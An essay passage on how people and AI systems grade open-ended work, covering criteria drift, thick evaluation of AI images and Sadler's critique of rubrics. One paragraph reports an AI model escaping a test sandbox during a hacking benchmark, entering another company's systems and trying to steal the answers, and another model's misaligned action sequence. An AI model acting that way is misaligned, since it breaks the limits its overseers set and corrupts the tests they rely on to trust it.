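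A modern AI model also differs from Sibley's man, because it takes in the whole letter or picture and need not work from generalisations that anyone has formulated. It might pass the test Sibley sets for people, which is to recognise delicacy in cases that no known rule covers. A grader who wants sound verdicts need not care whether the model experiences anything. But even a model that passed would not have given anyone a list of criteria. Its users would be like a landlord who trusts an adviser with a good record and few explanations, and they would need to keep checking the model's record as the letters changed.

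### Better and worse judgements

Competent people disagree, so contextual judgement needs some way to tell a good verdict from a bad one. Occasionally there is independent evidence to check a verdict against. GBH's *Is Wine Tasting Junk Science* (2014) recounts a story from *Don Quixote* that the philosopher David Hume used to defend refined taste. Two brothers taste a wine and call it excellent, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a trace of iron. People dismiss both criticisms until someone finishes the cask and finds a key on a leather string at the bottom. The key shows that each brother noticed something real, but not how far a hint of leather should count against a wine. Most essays and letters don't come with even this kind of evidence.

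Reasons given after the verdict can serve some of the same purposes. Sibley lists the methods critics use to support their judgements. They point to ordinary features, name the quality they want others to see, or link the two. They also use metaphors, comparisons, repetition and even gestures. These methods direct other people's attention, and they succeed if those people look again and see what the critic saw. They don't prove the verdict in the way that counting sides proves that a figure has fourteen. An adviser might say, "Read the second paragraph as if you had lived there for thirty years." If the landlord rereads it and winces, the reason has succeeded. But a skilled adviser could also persuade the landlord that there is a fault when there isn't, so it helps to ask a reader who hasn't heard the argument.

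Comparison makes a vague complaint more precise. Sibley's critic asks how a picture would look if one patch were a lighter yellow and further to the right. Similarly, the adviser can delete the holiday remark and compare the two versions. If the version without it is plainly better, the remark was a fault, whatever we call the fault. Graders can also compare separate pieces of work, as they do in the method known as comparative judgement.

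Peers can correct an evaluator's factual errors, such as a wrong count of tenants with children, and notice what the evaluator missed. Tsoukas (2002) argues that new knowledge arises when social interaction changes people's skilled performance, rather than when tacit knowledge becomes explicit. If so, advisers who discuss letters together may improve even if none of them writes a rule.

However, correction by peers can become circular. Sibley admits that a critic who has tried everything may conclude that the other person lacks sensitivity. If a group counts only those who agree with it as competent, its agreement is worthless as evidence. Advisers can reduce this risk by choosing colleagues for their experience, before anyone knows their verdicts, and by having them read the letter separately before they discuss it.

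### Evaluating programmes from close up

Evaluators of schools and public services turned these ideas into methods. In the 1970s Robert Stake proposed responsive evaluation. He contrasted it with "preordinate" evaluation, which starts from a programme's stated goals and tests whether it has met them. A responsive evaluator pays more attention to what happens in the programme than to what its managers intended, looks for the issues that matter to the people involved, and reports their differing values.

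Suppose a council pays for temporary housing during repairs, and its goal is to house every tenant within a week. A preordinate evaluator would count the days. A responsive evaluator would also visit, and might learn that families were housed on time but so far from their schools that children stopped attending. School attendance would then become a criterion, although nobody had planned to assess it.

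Elliot Eisner, who came to education from art, compared the evaluator to a connoisseur. A connoisseur of teaching notices differences between lessons that a casual visitor would miss. Eisner thought this private appreciation was not enough, so he paired it with criticism, a public account that describes, interprets and appraises a classroom so that other people can see what the connoisseur saw. Readers can test such an account by returning to the classroom and checking whether they see what it describes. Sibley's critic does much the same when pointing at a picture.

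Egon Guba and Yvonna Lincoln, in *Fourth Generation Evaluation* (1989), gave less authority to the evaluator's own judgement. Their evaluator collects the claims, concerns and issues of each group with a stake in the programme, puts each group's views to the others, and tries to negotiate an agreement. Anything still in dispute is kept for further negotiation. In the council's case, tenants, housing officers and head teachers would settle together how much a long school journey should count. Negotiation includes people a connoisseur might overlook, but an agreement may reflect who had the most confidence or the most to lose, and the evaluator still has to judge whether it was fair.

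### Thick evaluations of AI images

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) use a similar approach to evaluate AI-generated images of people's cultures in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*. They take the word "thick" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink records that one eye closed, while a thick description explains that the wink was a signal between conspirators, or a parody of one. They argue that most evaluations of cultural representation are thin. Some measure how closely generated images resemble reference images, and others use software to classify skin tone, although people in a given culture may not tell groups apart by skin tone.

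The study involved 37 people: 11 in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Local partners helped recruit participants who differed in religion, region, language and other ways that mattered in each country. They first wrote prompts from their own experience, such as "a group of Punjabi women in front of Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore". A researcher generated the images, and each participant commented alone on whether the images represented his or her culture well. The researchers deliberately didn't define "good" or "representation". The participants then joined workshops of about four hours, in person in Sri Lanka and Pakistan and online in India. There they discussed what they wanted from such images, tried to improve the prompts and talked about the results.

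Qadri and colleagues grouped the comments into five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it concerns | Something a participant noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Whether a particular object looks right | Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower had the wrong form |
| Missingness | Whether expected things are absent | No beaches in pictures of an island |
| Specificity | Whether details fit the particular subculture | A sari looked northern, not Marathi |
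| Coherence | Whether the elements belong together | People boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship |
| Connotation | What the image suggests | Beards on every man, echoing a Western stereotype of Pakistan |

Existing thin metrics work well only for incorrectness, because the picture of the tower can be compared with the real one. They work least well for connotation. Many Pakistani men do have beards, so each picture of a bearded man could be accurate on its own while the whole set repeats a stereotype.

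The participants also disagreed about what a good picture would show, and their answers depended on the setting. A woman from Kashmir explained that adding women in hijabs might make images more diverse elsewhere, but in Kashmir, where most people are Muslim, diversity would also mean showing Muslim women without hijabs and women of other religions. In Pakistan, one participant defended pictures of women in traditional clothes as typical of the culture, and another replied that one picture in four could show a more modern woman. The participants also debated whether city scenes should leave out electricity poles. One said that officials would want the best images of Pakistan, but that the group wanted stray cats and poles.

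Some of the discussion filled gaps in knowledge. People from different parts of Pakistan discovered that they celebrated the festival of Nauroz in different ways, and one had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi. At other times participants knew that an image was wrong but could say only that it had a "vibe" or an "energy". Qadri and colleagues conclude that people could not necessarily make this knowledge explicit in a rubric. Polanyi would expect this, but people's difficulty in a four-hour workshop doesn't show that longer analysis would fail.

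Several of the other observations would be easy to turn into checks. Once someone has remarked that pictures of Sri Lanka never include beaches, anyone can count the pictures that show one. The workshops were needed far more to find that criterion than to apply it. Evaluators could also put connotation on a list for the next set of images, but they would still need people who know the culture to judge it.

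Qadri and colleagues want to use thin evaluation for matters such as the shape of a landmark and thick evaluation for social meaning. They present this division of labour as a hypothesis that needs testing. They also acknowledge that thick evaluation takes time and is hard to scale, and they don't claim that their findings apply beyond the places they studied. The researchers did not score the same images with thin metrics, so the study shows what the participants cared about but not how often a metric would have missed it. The participants were also fairly young, with 17 of the 37 under 25 and only four aged 45 or older, which could matter when people judge whether clothes or buildings look out of date.

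### Two meanings of "context"

The participants in these workshops needed to know about life in Lahore or Colombo, but not which model had made a picture or with what settings. For them, context meant the setting in which people would see and interpret the work.

AI researchers often use "context" differently, to mean the conditions under which a system's behaviour arose. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a closed test environment while taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. The model got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to steal the benchmark's solutions. OpenAI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test. A perfect score obtained with stolen solutions would mean something very different from one earned by solving the problems, and nobody could tell from the score alone which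 had happened.

Finding out about such conditions doesn't always require contextual judgement. An investigator can use a checklist written in advance to record whether the safeguards were on, whether the model could reach the internet, and whether it opened the file of answers, and may be able to answer all three from logs. Conversely, an evaluator can know every detail of the circumstances in which a letter was written and still not know how a tenant will react to it.

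Some cases require both measurement and contextual judgement. OpenAI reported that a model used inside the company had taken sequences of actions that suggested misaligned behaviour when considered together, although no single action would have raised an alarm. An evaluator needs the logs to know what the model did and what it had permission to do. The evaluator must then read the sequence as a whole to judge whether the behaviour was misaligned, because each action could pass a checklist on its own.

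## How criteria change while people grade

An adviser who notices misplaced cheerfulness in one tenant letter will probably look for it in the next. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" for this in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They had built a tool to help people check large numbers of AI outputs, and found that its users kept changing their minds about what to check.

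### The study that named criteria drift

The tool, EvalGen, turns criteria into automatic tests. GPT-4 reads the instructions for the system being evaluated and suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate tests for each criterion, as short programs or as instructions for a model judge. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the test that agrees best with the user's marks.

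Shankar and colleagues had nine practitioners who had already built products with language models try EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. They gave the participants 100 tweets, with GPT-3.5-Turbo's output for each one. The model was instructed to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, describe each in a sentence, and not extract hashtags as entities. Participants graded only some of the outputs, and a few stopped after ten.

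Participants added criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not expected, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants required the extracted entities to be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with even one entity that wasn't. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. In Sadler's terms, they lowered their standard while keeping the same criterion.

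Shankar and colleagues observed both kinds of change in the same five people. A sixth person noticed that some outputs kept a hashtag whole while others turned "#Nike" into "Nike", and began to wonder whether "Nike" was acceptable. Two of the five came to opposite views on this. One thought the model should not extract Nike at all if it appeared only as a hashtag, while the other accepted "Nike" without the hash. EvalGen gave both the same test, which checked for the hash character and matched the second person's grades but not the first's.

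One participant twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Anyone who saw only these grades would have seen a steady standard, and EvalGen would have chosen tests to match marks that the participant no longer agreed with.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that criteria cannot be fully determined before people judge outputs, which is a much broader claim than their study can support. The study involved nine people, all but one of whom stayed with the same task, and the outputs came from a single model that is now several generations old. Six participants began by asking GPT-4 to suggest criteria, so they had not spent long thinking about their own. Nobody prepared a careful list first for comparison. The study better supports the narrower claim that experienced people with apparently usable criteria may change them within minutes of seeing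 real outputs. Some of these changes produce what Sadler calls emergent criteria, but drift also includes changes to criteria that were on the list from the start.

### Criteria before and after seeing outputs

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) more carefully separated writing criteria before seeing any answers from revising them afterwards. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. Each participant worked through three requests to an AI system, such as one for advice on losing weight. For each request, they spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer, then about 15 minutes reading three answers from different models and adding to or refining their criteria. Five language models went through the same two stages.

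All the groups wrote roughly as many criteria after seeing the answers as before, but the topics of the criteria changed. The table shows some of the largest changes among the dietitians.

| Subject of the criteria | Average per dietitian before seeing answers | Average added or refined afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that people can understand | 0 | 4.2 |
| Visual layout | 0 | 1.4 |
| Asking the client follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 |
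| Fitting the advice to the client | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The lower numbers in the last column show only that the dietitians had less to add on those subjects, not that they had abandoned their earlier criteria. The increase in criteria about wording is more informative. Before reading any answers, the dietitians wrote about protein, sugar and calories, but none mentioned whether a client would understand the advice, though presumably they would have agreed, if asked, that it mattered.

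People added many of the new criteria after finding faults in the answers. One dietitian thought an answer recommended harmful diets, and added a criterion that answers should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. Lay users asked for missing information, such as a calorie threshold.

Other new criteria described things the answers already did, and on these the experts, lay users and models began to converge. After one answer opened by telling the user that a breakfast cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should give this verdict right away. Experts who had not mentioned bulleted lists or an encouraging tone began to ask for them after seeing them in answers. Some models added a criterion about sugar content only after an answer had mentioned it, although a dietitian had thought of it from the request alone.

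Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is real drift and how much resembles overfitting, in which a system learns the peculiarities of its examples instead of a general pattern. For example, a dietitian who has just read a clear bulleted answer may start requiring bullets, and then mark down an equally clear answer in paragraphs. The study cannot separate the two, partly because no group spent the second 15 minutes reconsidering its criteria without seeing answers, so some of the additions may have come from having more time to think.

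### When experts' scores move

The dietitians could at least write down what they wanted. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether such statements help a model predict an expert's scores. Nine experts had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers then asked the experts about their professional background, their criteria and their reasons for scoring particular examples, and used different parts of this information to adjust a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, to imitate each expert.

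When the researchers used only the expert's background, the model gave exactly the expert's score between 20% and 39% of the time. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered this rate for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. In the worst case, the rate fell from about 32% to 18%.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied on tacit knowledge, which would fit Polanyi's account of skill. They also point out that the experts described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so the descriptions may be rationalisations. The model, a small one from 2024, may also have made poor use of the written criteria, even if they were accurate. A stronger model given the same descriptions might do better, so the result is weak evidence that the experts' criteria could not be put into words.

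Lin and colleagues also asked experts to rescore some proposals about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose and 25% fell, each by one point. The paper doesn't give the number of cases, and these percentages could come from as few as eight scores. Changes in both directions might also reflect ordinary inconsistency rather than changed criteria.

In a larger study, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate seven research ideas in their own field, and then another seven, typically about three weeks later. One idea appeared in both sets, though the researchers did not know it would. Its average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which was not statistically significant, but individual ratings moved much more. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating would have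 to change by more than about 4.4 points for us to be confident that the change was more than noise.

They also estimated how much weight the researchers gave to eight qualities, including originality and clarity, and found no significant change between the two rounds. A person's scores can therefore vary considerably while their priorities stay roughly the same. However, the researchers worked from a fixed list, so the study could not have detected a ninth quality that occurred to someone while scoring.

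### Three explanations

A criterion that a grader adds while grading may be one they already held. The dietitian who ruled out the paleo diet also had a criterion against ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, so the objection to paleo was probably an old one that the answer brought to mind. If this explanation is right, grading helps people discover what they want, so their later grades are more accurate and deserve more trust than their earlier ones.

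Alternatively, the grader may have had no view before seeing the output. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form preferences while answering a question, rather than recalling ones they already have. His evidence includes cases where different ways of asking produce opposite answers. Given one bet with a likely small win and another with an unlikely large win, many people choose the first but put a higher price on the second. The EvalGen participants may similarly have had no opinion about "Nike" and "#Nike" until they saw both. If so, they had no earlier preference that their first grades could have misrepresented, and a different first example might have led them to a different rule.

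Graders may also adjust their standards to fit the outputs they see. This seems the most natural explanation for why the two participants relaxed their rule about proper nouns, since the outputs kept breaking it. Such drift would be worrying for anyone who relies on the results, because graders could come to expect less of a poor system and give it better grades.

People's standards can also rise as outputs improve. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one, call a tie or say that both are bad. They looked only at pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed between May 2023 and August 2024, while much better models were joining the site. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71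 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

The rise was almost as large after the researchers adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions, so harder questions in 2024 were not the main cause. Newcomers to the site were not the whole cause either, because the rise also appeared when the researchers compared votes from the same network address over time. Voters who did choose a winner in 2024 picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. Voters came to expect more of an acceptable answer without changing how they ranked the models.

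This fits the idea that standards depend on the answers available, but it does not rule out discovery. Chen and colleagues count voters as pickier whether they require more of an answer or notice more of its flaws. Someone who has learned to spot invented facts may reject an answer they would have accepted a year earlier, even though what they want has not changed.

### A test using old letters

Regrading could help separate the explanations. Suppose 90 housing advisers write criteria for the tenant letter and then grade the same ten letters. The organisers randomly divide the advisers into three groups of 30. One group reads 40 more letters that are mostly poor, and another reads 40 that are mostly excellent. The third spends the same time reconsidering its criteria without reading more letters, a comparison missing from the study by Szymanski and colleagues.

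A month later, all the advisers regrade the original ten letters, shuffled among new ones and without their earlier grades. Otherwise, some advisers would repeat their old grades to stay consistent, as the EvalGen participant did. The organisers also ask the third group about criteria that only the other groups came up with. They ask half the group whether describing the move as a holiday would be a fault, and the other half how many marks they would deduct for it.

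| Explanation | Grades for the original ten letters | The third group's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers discover criteria they already held | Both reading groups mark down the same faults they had overlooked | Most advisers accept the criterion, however the organisers ask |
| Advisers form criteria on the spot | Changes depend on which letters an adviser happened to read, with no consistent direction | Answers depend on how the organisers ask |
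| Advisers bend their standard towards the letters | Grades rise after poor letters and fall after excellent ones | No clear prediction |

The third group would also show how much grades vary when advisers have seen no further letters. That matters because, as Zhang and colleagues found, a change of a few points in one person's grade may not be meaningful. But averaging over ten letters and 30 advisers would reveal much smaller shifts.

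Even so, reading 40 letters in an afternoon might not be enough to change an adviser's standards. People on Chatbot Arena became harsher over months, but not immediately after seeing a strong model. If the two reading groups gave similar grades, the organisers could rule out a quick effect but not a slow one. The results might also differ between criteria. An adviser could realise they had always disliked false cheerfulness and, in the same afternoon, become more tolerant of long sentences because every letter was full of them.

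### Whether preparation stops the drift

Criteria drift may only show that people started grading before they were ready. The instruction about hashtags was ambiguous, and a short trial would have exposed the problem. One EvalGen participant said the tool should make everyone look at 20 or more examples first. If new criteria stop appearing after enough examples, evaluators could use practice outputs to settle the list of criteria before grading.

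Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process in developing *L2-Bench*, a test for AI systems that help to teach English. They began with established frameworks for what language teachers should be able to do. When they wrote realistic tasks and tried to specify a competent response to each, they found gaps and ambiguities in their definitions. For example, the frameworks did not cover the skills needed for a simulated practice conversation, such as taking turns, because human teachers were assumed to have them. The team also developed the rubric's structure while working out how to score very different tasks consistently.

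To limit drift in their criteria, Edgell and colleagues settled 72 criteria for particular teaching skills and nine that apply to every task before they generated criteria for individual tasks. Some weights still depend on the setting, but a rule fixed in advance determines them. Suitability for the learner's age, for instance, counts for ten points with primary-school children and two with adults.

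This is a developers' account, not an experiment. It does not record how many criteria changed at each stage, or whether more would have appeared if the team had kept going. People could still disagree about how to apply the criteria after the wording was fixed. When practitioners scored the benchmark's own expert reference answers, they judged that the answers met only 80.9% of the criteria, although the developers had expected nearly 100%. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem in training, where a criterion's meaning may shift while its wording stays the same, but notes that this still needs empirical validation.

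Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled their participants' criteria, because the participants were adapting to the behaviour of a particular model. They compare grading to what courts do, where new cases keep testing old rules. But their sessions were too short to show whether the changes were slowing down. Counting new criteria as grading continues would show this. If a team added six criteria during its first ten outputs, two during the next ten and none during the 30 after that, the list would look complete for outputs of that kind. If the team then switched to a new model and immediately added four more, the list would have been complete only for the old model's faults.

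Preparation probably works best when the task and the source of the outputs stay the same. It can reveal most of the common faults and make people decide what "no hashtags" means. It is less likely to keep a standard steady for years while the alternatives improve. The Chatbot Arena votes came from untrained members of the public, so they don't show how far trained graders with a written standard would drift. But trained graders also see better work over time.

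Evaluators can measure this change by including some unchanged work in every round. Chen and colleagues corrected the votes on each fixed model using the month-by-month change in votes on the other fixed models. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19. A housing association could keep ten old letters and mix them into each year's batch. If the old letters' grades fell by half a point on average, the association would know that its advisers had become stricter, and could allow for that before concluding that this year's drafters were worse.

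## The argument that no advance list can be complete

A housing association can mix old letters into each year's batch to find out whether its advisers have become stricter, but this check can't detect whether their criteria leave something out. Sadler argues that preset criteria often do leave something out when the work has no single correct answer, as with an essay, a design or a performance. On this view, graders who scored each criterion on a fixed list and combined the scores would give many works the wrong grade, even if they applied the method without mistakes.

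Suppose a third person drafts a letter to the tenants. Letter C scores 7 each for completeness, clarity and tone, as letter B did. But letter C also lists which flats will be empty and on which dates, and the landlord plans to pin it up by the front door, where a burglar could read it. Letter B is plainly better, yet any rule that uses only the three scores must rate the letters equally, however it weights them.

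Sadler calls this condition indeterminacy, meaning that the criteria and the rule for combining them cannot, on their own, produce the right grade for every work of that kind. More information can clear up ambiguity, but not indeterminacy. The landlord may know everything about letter C and still have nowhere on the form to record what is wrong with it.

Sadler's case rests on four premises:

1. A list short enough to use contains only some of the criteria that could matter.
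2. Some criteria are difficult or impossible to put into words.
3. The criteria on the list overlap, and their meaning shifts with the work.
4. A fixed rule for combining scores misses thresholds and interactions between criteria.

Sadler concludes that for some works the system cannot produce the right grade. The argument doesn't need all four premises, since a grade can be wrong because one criterion is missing or because the rule for combining the right criteria is bad. But the premises describe different problems, and some are easier to fix than others.

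### What Sadler observed

The argument grew out of six things that Sadler noticed about how university teachers grade with preset criteria.

- Graders form a view of the whole work and notice particular features in the same reading. They fill in the scores for separate criteria afterwards, and some decide the total first and share out the points to match.
- The calculated grade sometimes conflicts with the grader's overall judgement. A brilliant work may not be outstanding on every criterion, and a work that does well on every criterion may be mediocre. Graders commonly adjust the scores until the formula gives the grade they believe in.
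- A criterion that is not on the list may turn out to be crucial. Using it would break an implicit promise to students, and mentioning it would reveal that the list was inadequate.
- Criteria that looked separate on paper blur together during grading. After scoring several, a grader may find that the next one has nothing left to describe.
- Teachers use different lists for the same kind of work, and few people ask whether the lists would lead to the same grades.
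- Graders often agree on the overall grade but disagree substantially about the separate criteria.

Sadler investigated these patterns in conversations with academics. Some recognised a pattern immediately, while others did so only after hearing a detailed description or when it next happened to them. Sadler doesn't count how often any of the patterns occurs, and a detailed description may prompt people to recognise something they would never have reported themselves. Records of grades would not show how common the patterns are either, because if graders adjust their scores to match their overall judgement, the formula's result will always appear to match that judgement.

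Other critics of rubrics have similarly weak evidence. In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) examined 27 publications and found that, with few exceptions, the evidence for the criticisms was neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. Many also assumed that teachers use rubrics only to award final grades. According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics*, most of the remaining criticisms no longer apply if teachers instead use rubrics to help students improve their work.

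The evidence on how often lists produce wrong grades is weak. That doesn't refute Sadler, because a single case like letter C is enough to show that a particular list is incomplete, but the frequency matters to anyone deciding whether to give up a rubric. A list may be well worth keeping if it produces one wrong grade in a thousand, but probably not if it produces one in five.

### Short lists and longer ones

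Published lists for essays commonly contain between six and twelve criteria, whereas Sadler collected more than 50. Even a list of twelve leaves out at least 38 of these. Teachers choose the criteria they expect to matter most, so each omitted criterion may be important in only a few essays, but together the omitted criteria affect more. If each of 38 omitted criteria were decisive in one essay in a hundred, independently of the others, at least one would be decisive in about 32% of essays. If each were decisive in one essay in a thousand, the figure would be below 4%. Sadler doesn't estimate how often omitted criteria matter, so the practical importance of this premise is uncertain.

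Sadler's two-part test for a sufficient list, introduced earlier, can at least show that a list has a gap. If letter C scored 10 on all three criteria but revealed to burglars which flats were empty, it would be unfit to send, so the list would fail the test.

A list also fails the test if somebody can find an outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, but this part of the test may be too strict. A wonderful letter with two clumsy sentences might score only 7 for clarity, even if the landlord's list contains everything that matters. Such a letter is evidence against requiring top scores on every criterion, but it doesn't necessarily show that the list is incomplete.

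Both parts of the test require someone who can recognise good work without consulting the list. A person who believes the list defines quality could reject every counterexample and insist that letter C is excellent because it has three scores of 10. It is hard to prove this person wrong by citing another grader's opinion. The burglary risk is a more persuasive objection because it concerns something the landlord wanted from the letter all along.

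The landlord can add "does not reveal which flats will be empty" to the list, and can do the same for any other fault that somebody has recognised. But even if each letter has a list of everything that matters about it, it doesn't follow that a single list works for all letters, including those nobody has written yet. The landlord could add a catch-all criterion, "has no other serious fault", but the grader would then need contextual judgement to decide what counts as a serious fault.

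Sadler also objects to longer lists because the more parts a grader divides a work into, the harder it is to put them back together. The list doesn't supply what connected them. This is a serious problem for essays. A grader could split "coherence" into ten criteria about links between paragraphs, find that an essay meets all ten, and still see that its argument doesn't lead to a conclusion. It is less of a problem for faults that matter by themselves. Someone can decide to remove the list of empty flats from the letter without considering how it relates to the letter's prose style.

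### Criteria that are hard to put into words

Some criteria are missing from lists because nobody has a word for them yet. Sadler says that people then give an existing word a special meaning, borrow one from another language or use a metaphor, especially in fields where new kinds of work are appearing. With enough use, the term becomes standard. Following Polanyi, Sadler adds that some criteria may be impossible to put into words, even in principle.

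The history of named criteria partly undercuts this premise, since a quality that nobody can put into words today may be on next year's rubric. A list can also include a term that nobody can define, such as "stage presence", if graders have learned to recognise it by watching performances together. The premise is a good reason to train graders with examples, but a weaker reason to think that the list must have a gap.

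Overlapping criteria cause trouble even when everyone understands the terms. Suppose a draft of the tenant letter hides the moving date in the middle of a long paragraph. One grader takes three points off for clarity. Another takes three points off for clarity and three off for tone, because anxious tenants will have to hunt for the date. With weights of 0.4 for clarity and 0.2 for tone, the first grader deducts 1.2 from the total and the second deducts 1.8, even though they may agree completely about what is wrong with the letter and how much it matters.

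Clearer definitions would solve some of these problems. 3:16 AM's *On the Fruitful Fusion of Williamson’s, Sorensen’s and Fine’s Theories Of Vagueness*, an essay on marking, distinguishes ambiguity, random error and vagueness. "Critical evaluation" is ambiguous if some markers take it to require counterarguments and others an assessment of the evidence, but a better instruction can fix that. Markers also make random errors when they are tired, and better procedures can reduce those. But "insightful" is vague, so even people who understand the word will meet essays that are neither clearly insightful nor clearly not. Adding detail to the rubric will not remove all these borderline cases.

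Product standards avoid most such cases by using properties that need little interpretation. For one class of safety goggles, the Australian and New Zealand standard has testers fire a steel ball about 6 mm across at 45 metres per second. A lens fails if, among other things, it cracks through into two or more pieces. A landlord could make clarity an equally firm criterion by defining it as an average of fewer than 15 words per sentence, but a letter of short, confusing sentences would then pass.

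### When the rule changes the winner

In the earlier example, letter A scored 10 for completeness, 9 for clarity and 2 for tone, and beat letter B on the weighted sum. If every letter must score at least 5 on each criterion, letter A's tone score rules it out and the landlord's choice changes.

| Rule | Letter A (10, 9, 2) | Letter B (7, 7, 7) | Preferred letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 8.0 | 7.0 | A |
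| At least 5 on every criterion | Fails | Passes | B |
| At least 9 on any one criterion | Passes | Fails | A |

Decision theorists call the rule in the second row conjunctive and the rule in the third row disjunctive. A conjunctive rule suits the tenant letter if one serious fault can spoil it. A disjunctive rule might suit a competition that wants work with at least one extraordinary quality. The scores are the same under each rule, so the landlord cannot decide which letter to send from the scores alone.

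No choice of weights can turn the sum into the conjunctive rule. Suppose the weights add up to 1 and a letter passes if its total reaches some cutoff. A letter with three scores of 5 has to pass, and its total is 5, so the cutoff can be no higher than 5. A letter with scores of 10, 10 and 4 has to fail. If the criterion with the 4 has weight t, this letter's total is 10 − 6t, which is below 5 only if t is more than five sixths. Since the 4 could be on any criterion, all three weights would have to be more than five sixths, which is impossible if they add up to 1.

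Adding scores also ignores interactions, where the value of one quality depends on another. A cheerful tone improves a letter that offers the tenants rooms in a good hotel, but may be insulting in one that offers them nothing. Under the weighted sum, raising the score for tone from 4 to 8 adds 0.8 to the total in both cases. Six criteria have 15 possible pairs, and Sadler counts more than 40 further combinations of three or more. Perhaps only a few of these matter in a given piece of work, but the usual analytic scheme doesn't score any of them.

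The arithmetic also assumes that two points are worth the same anywhere on the scale. For tone, moving from 2 to 4 might turn an offensive letter into a cold one, while moving from 8 to 10 might make a pleasant letter slightly more gracious. A landlord could reasonably care far more about the first improvement.

All this is a stronger argument against weighted sums than against preset criteria. The landlord can write a minimum score into the rules before any drafts arrive, as Maloo did by giving zero to any KWBench answer that failed a mandatory criterion. A designer can handle a known interaction by adding a term that multiplies two scores together. Sadler replies that graders may not know their ideal rule, and may even use different rules at different grade levels. If so, writing down a better rule is harder than it sounds, though not obviously impossible.

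A statistician might be able to find the advisers' rule by taking several hundred old letters that they had judged, each as a whole, and calculating which weights, thresholds and interactions best reproduce their verdicts. Sadler objects that teachers could not announce these weights to students beforehand, because the weights would come from data and not from a prior decision. But a university could calculate weights from last year's essays and publish them before this year's students start writing.

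Sadler's other objection is harder to answer. Fitting the formula to holistic judgements makes those judgements the standard of success for a method that universities adopted to avoid relying on them. Formulas have matched or beaten experts in some fields, but most essays have no external outcome against which to test a formula. However it is fitted, the formula also cannot separate letters B and C while their scores are identical.

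### Rules for applying rules

A separate argument, which goes back to Kant, concerns the use of any rule. Allison (2001), in *Kant's Theory of Taste*, explains it as a regress. To use a rule, a person has to decide whether a case falls under it. A further rule could guide that decision, but the person would then have to decide whether the case falls under the further rule, and so on without end. At some point people must be able to see that a rule applies without using another rule. Kant called this ability "a peculiar talent which can be practiced only, and cannot be taught".

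Suppose the landlord's rubric requires a considerate letter, and a note explains that considerate letters acknowledge the inconvenience. One draft contains the sentence "Some disruption may occur." The grader could ask for another note to help decide whether this acknowledges the inconvenience, perhaps one requiring the letter to mention the tenants' own difficulties. Someone would still have to judge whether the word "disruption" does that.

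Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a similar problem its best-known form in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil learns to write a series by adding 2 and does it correctly up to 1,000, but then continues 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that this continues the series in the same way. The teacher can offer another explanation of "add 2", but the pupil could misunderstand that too. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they do.

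The regress argument shows that applying any criterion requires judgement at some point. It does not show that criteria are useless or that a list has left one out. The argument applies to a 300-word limit as much as to originality, since someone has to decide whether "re-let" is one word or two. But graders nearly always agree on the word limit without further instructions. In practice, the two criteria differ in how much explanation graders need, and the regress argument cannot determine that.

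The argument still applies when a computer program counts the words, but some of the judgement happens earlier. The programmer decides once how to treat hyphens, and the program then applies that rule to every letter. The landlord still has to judge whether the program's count is the one that matters.

### The vehicle in the park

Lawyers have argued over a more specific version of the problem. In a lecture at Harvard in 1957, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart said that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. He later called this feature of rules "open texture".

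A preset criterion also has a penumbra of doubtful cases. If tenants must receive a month's notice of a move, a letter that arrives six weeks ahead passes and one that arrives the day before fails. Graders could reasonably disagree about a letter that the landlord posted 32 days before the move and the tenants received 27 days before it. But doubtful cases don't make the criterion useless. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, Hart answered sceptics about law that some unclear applications do not make laws unclear in general. Most laws are clear enough for people to follow easily.

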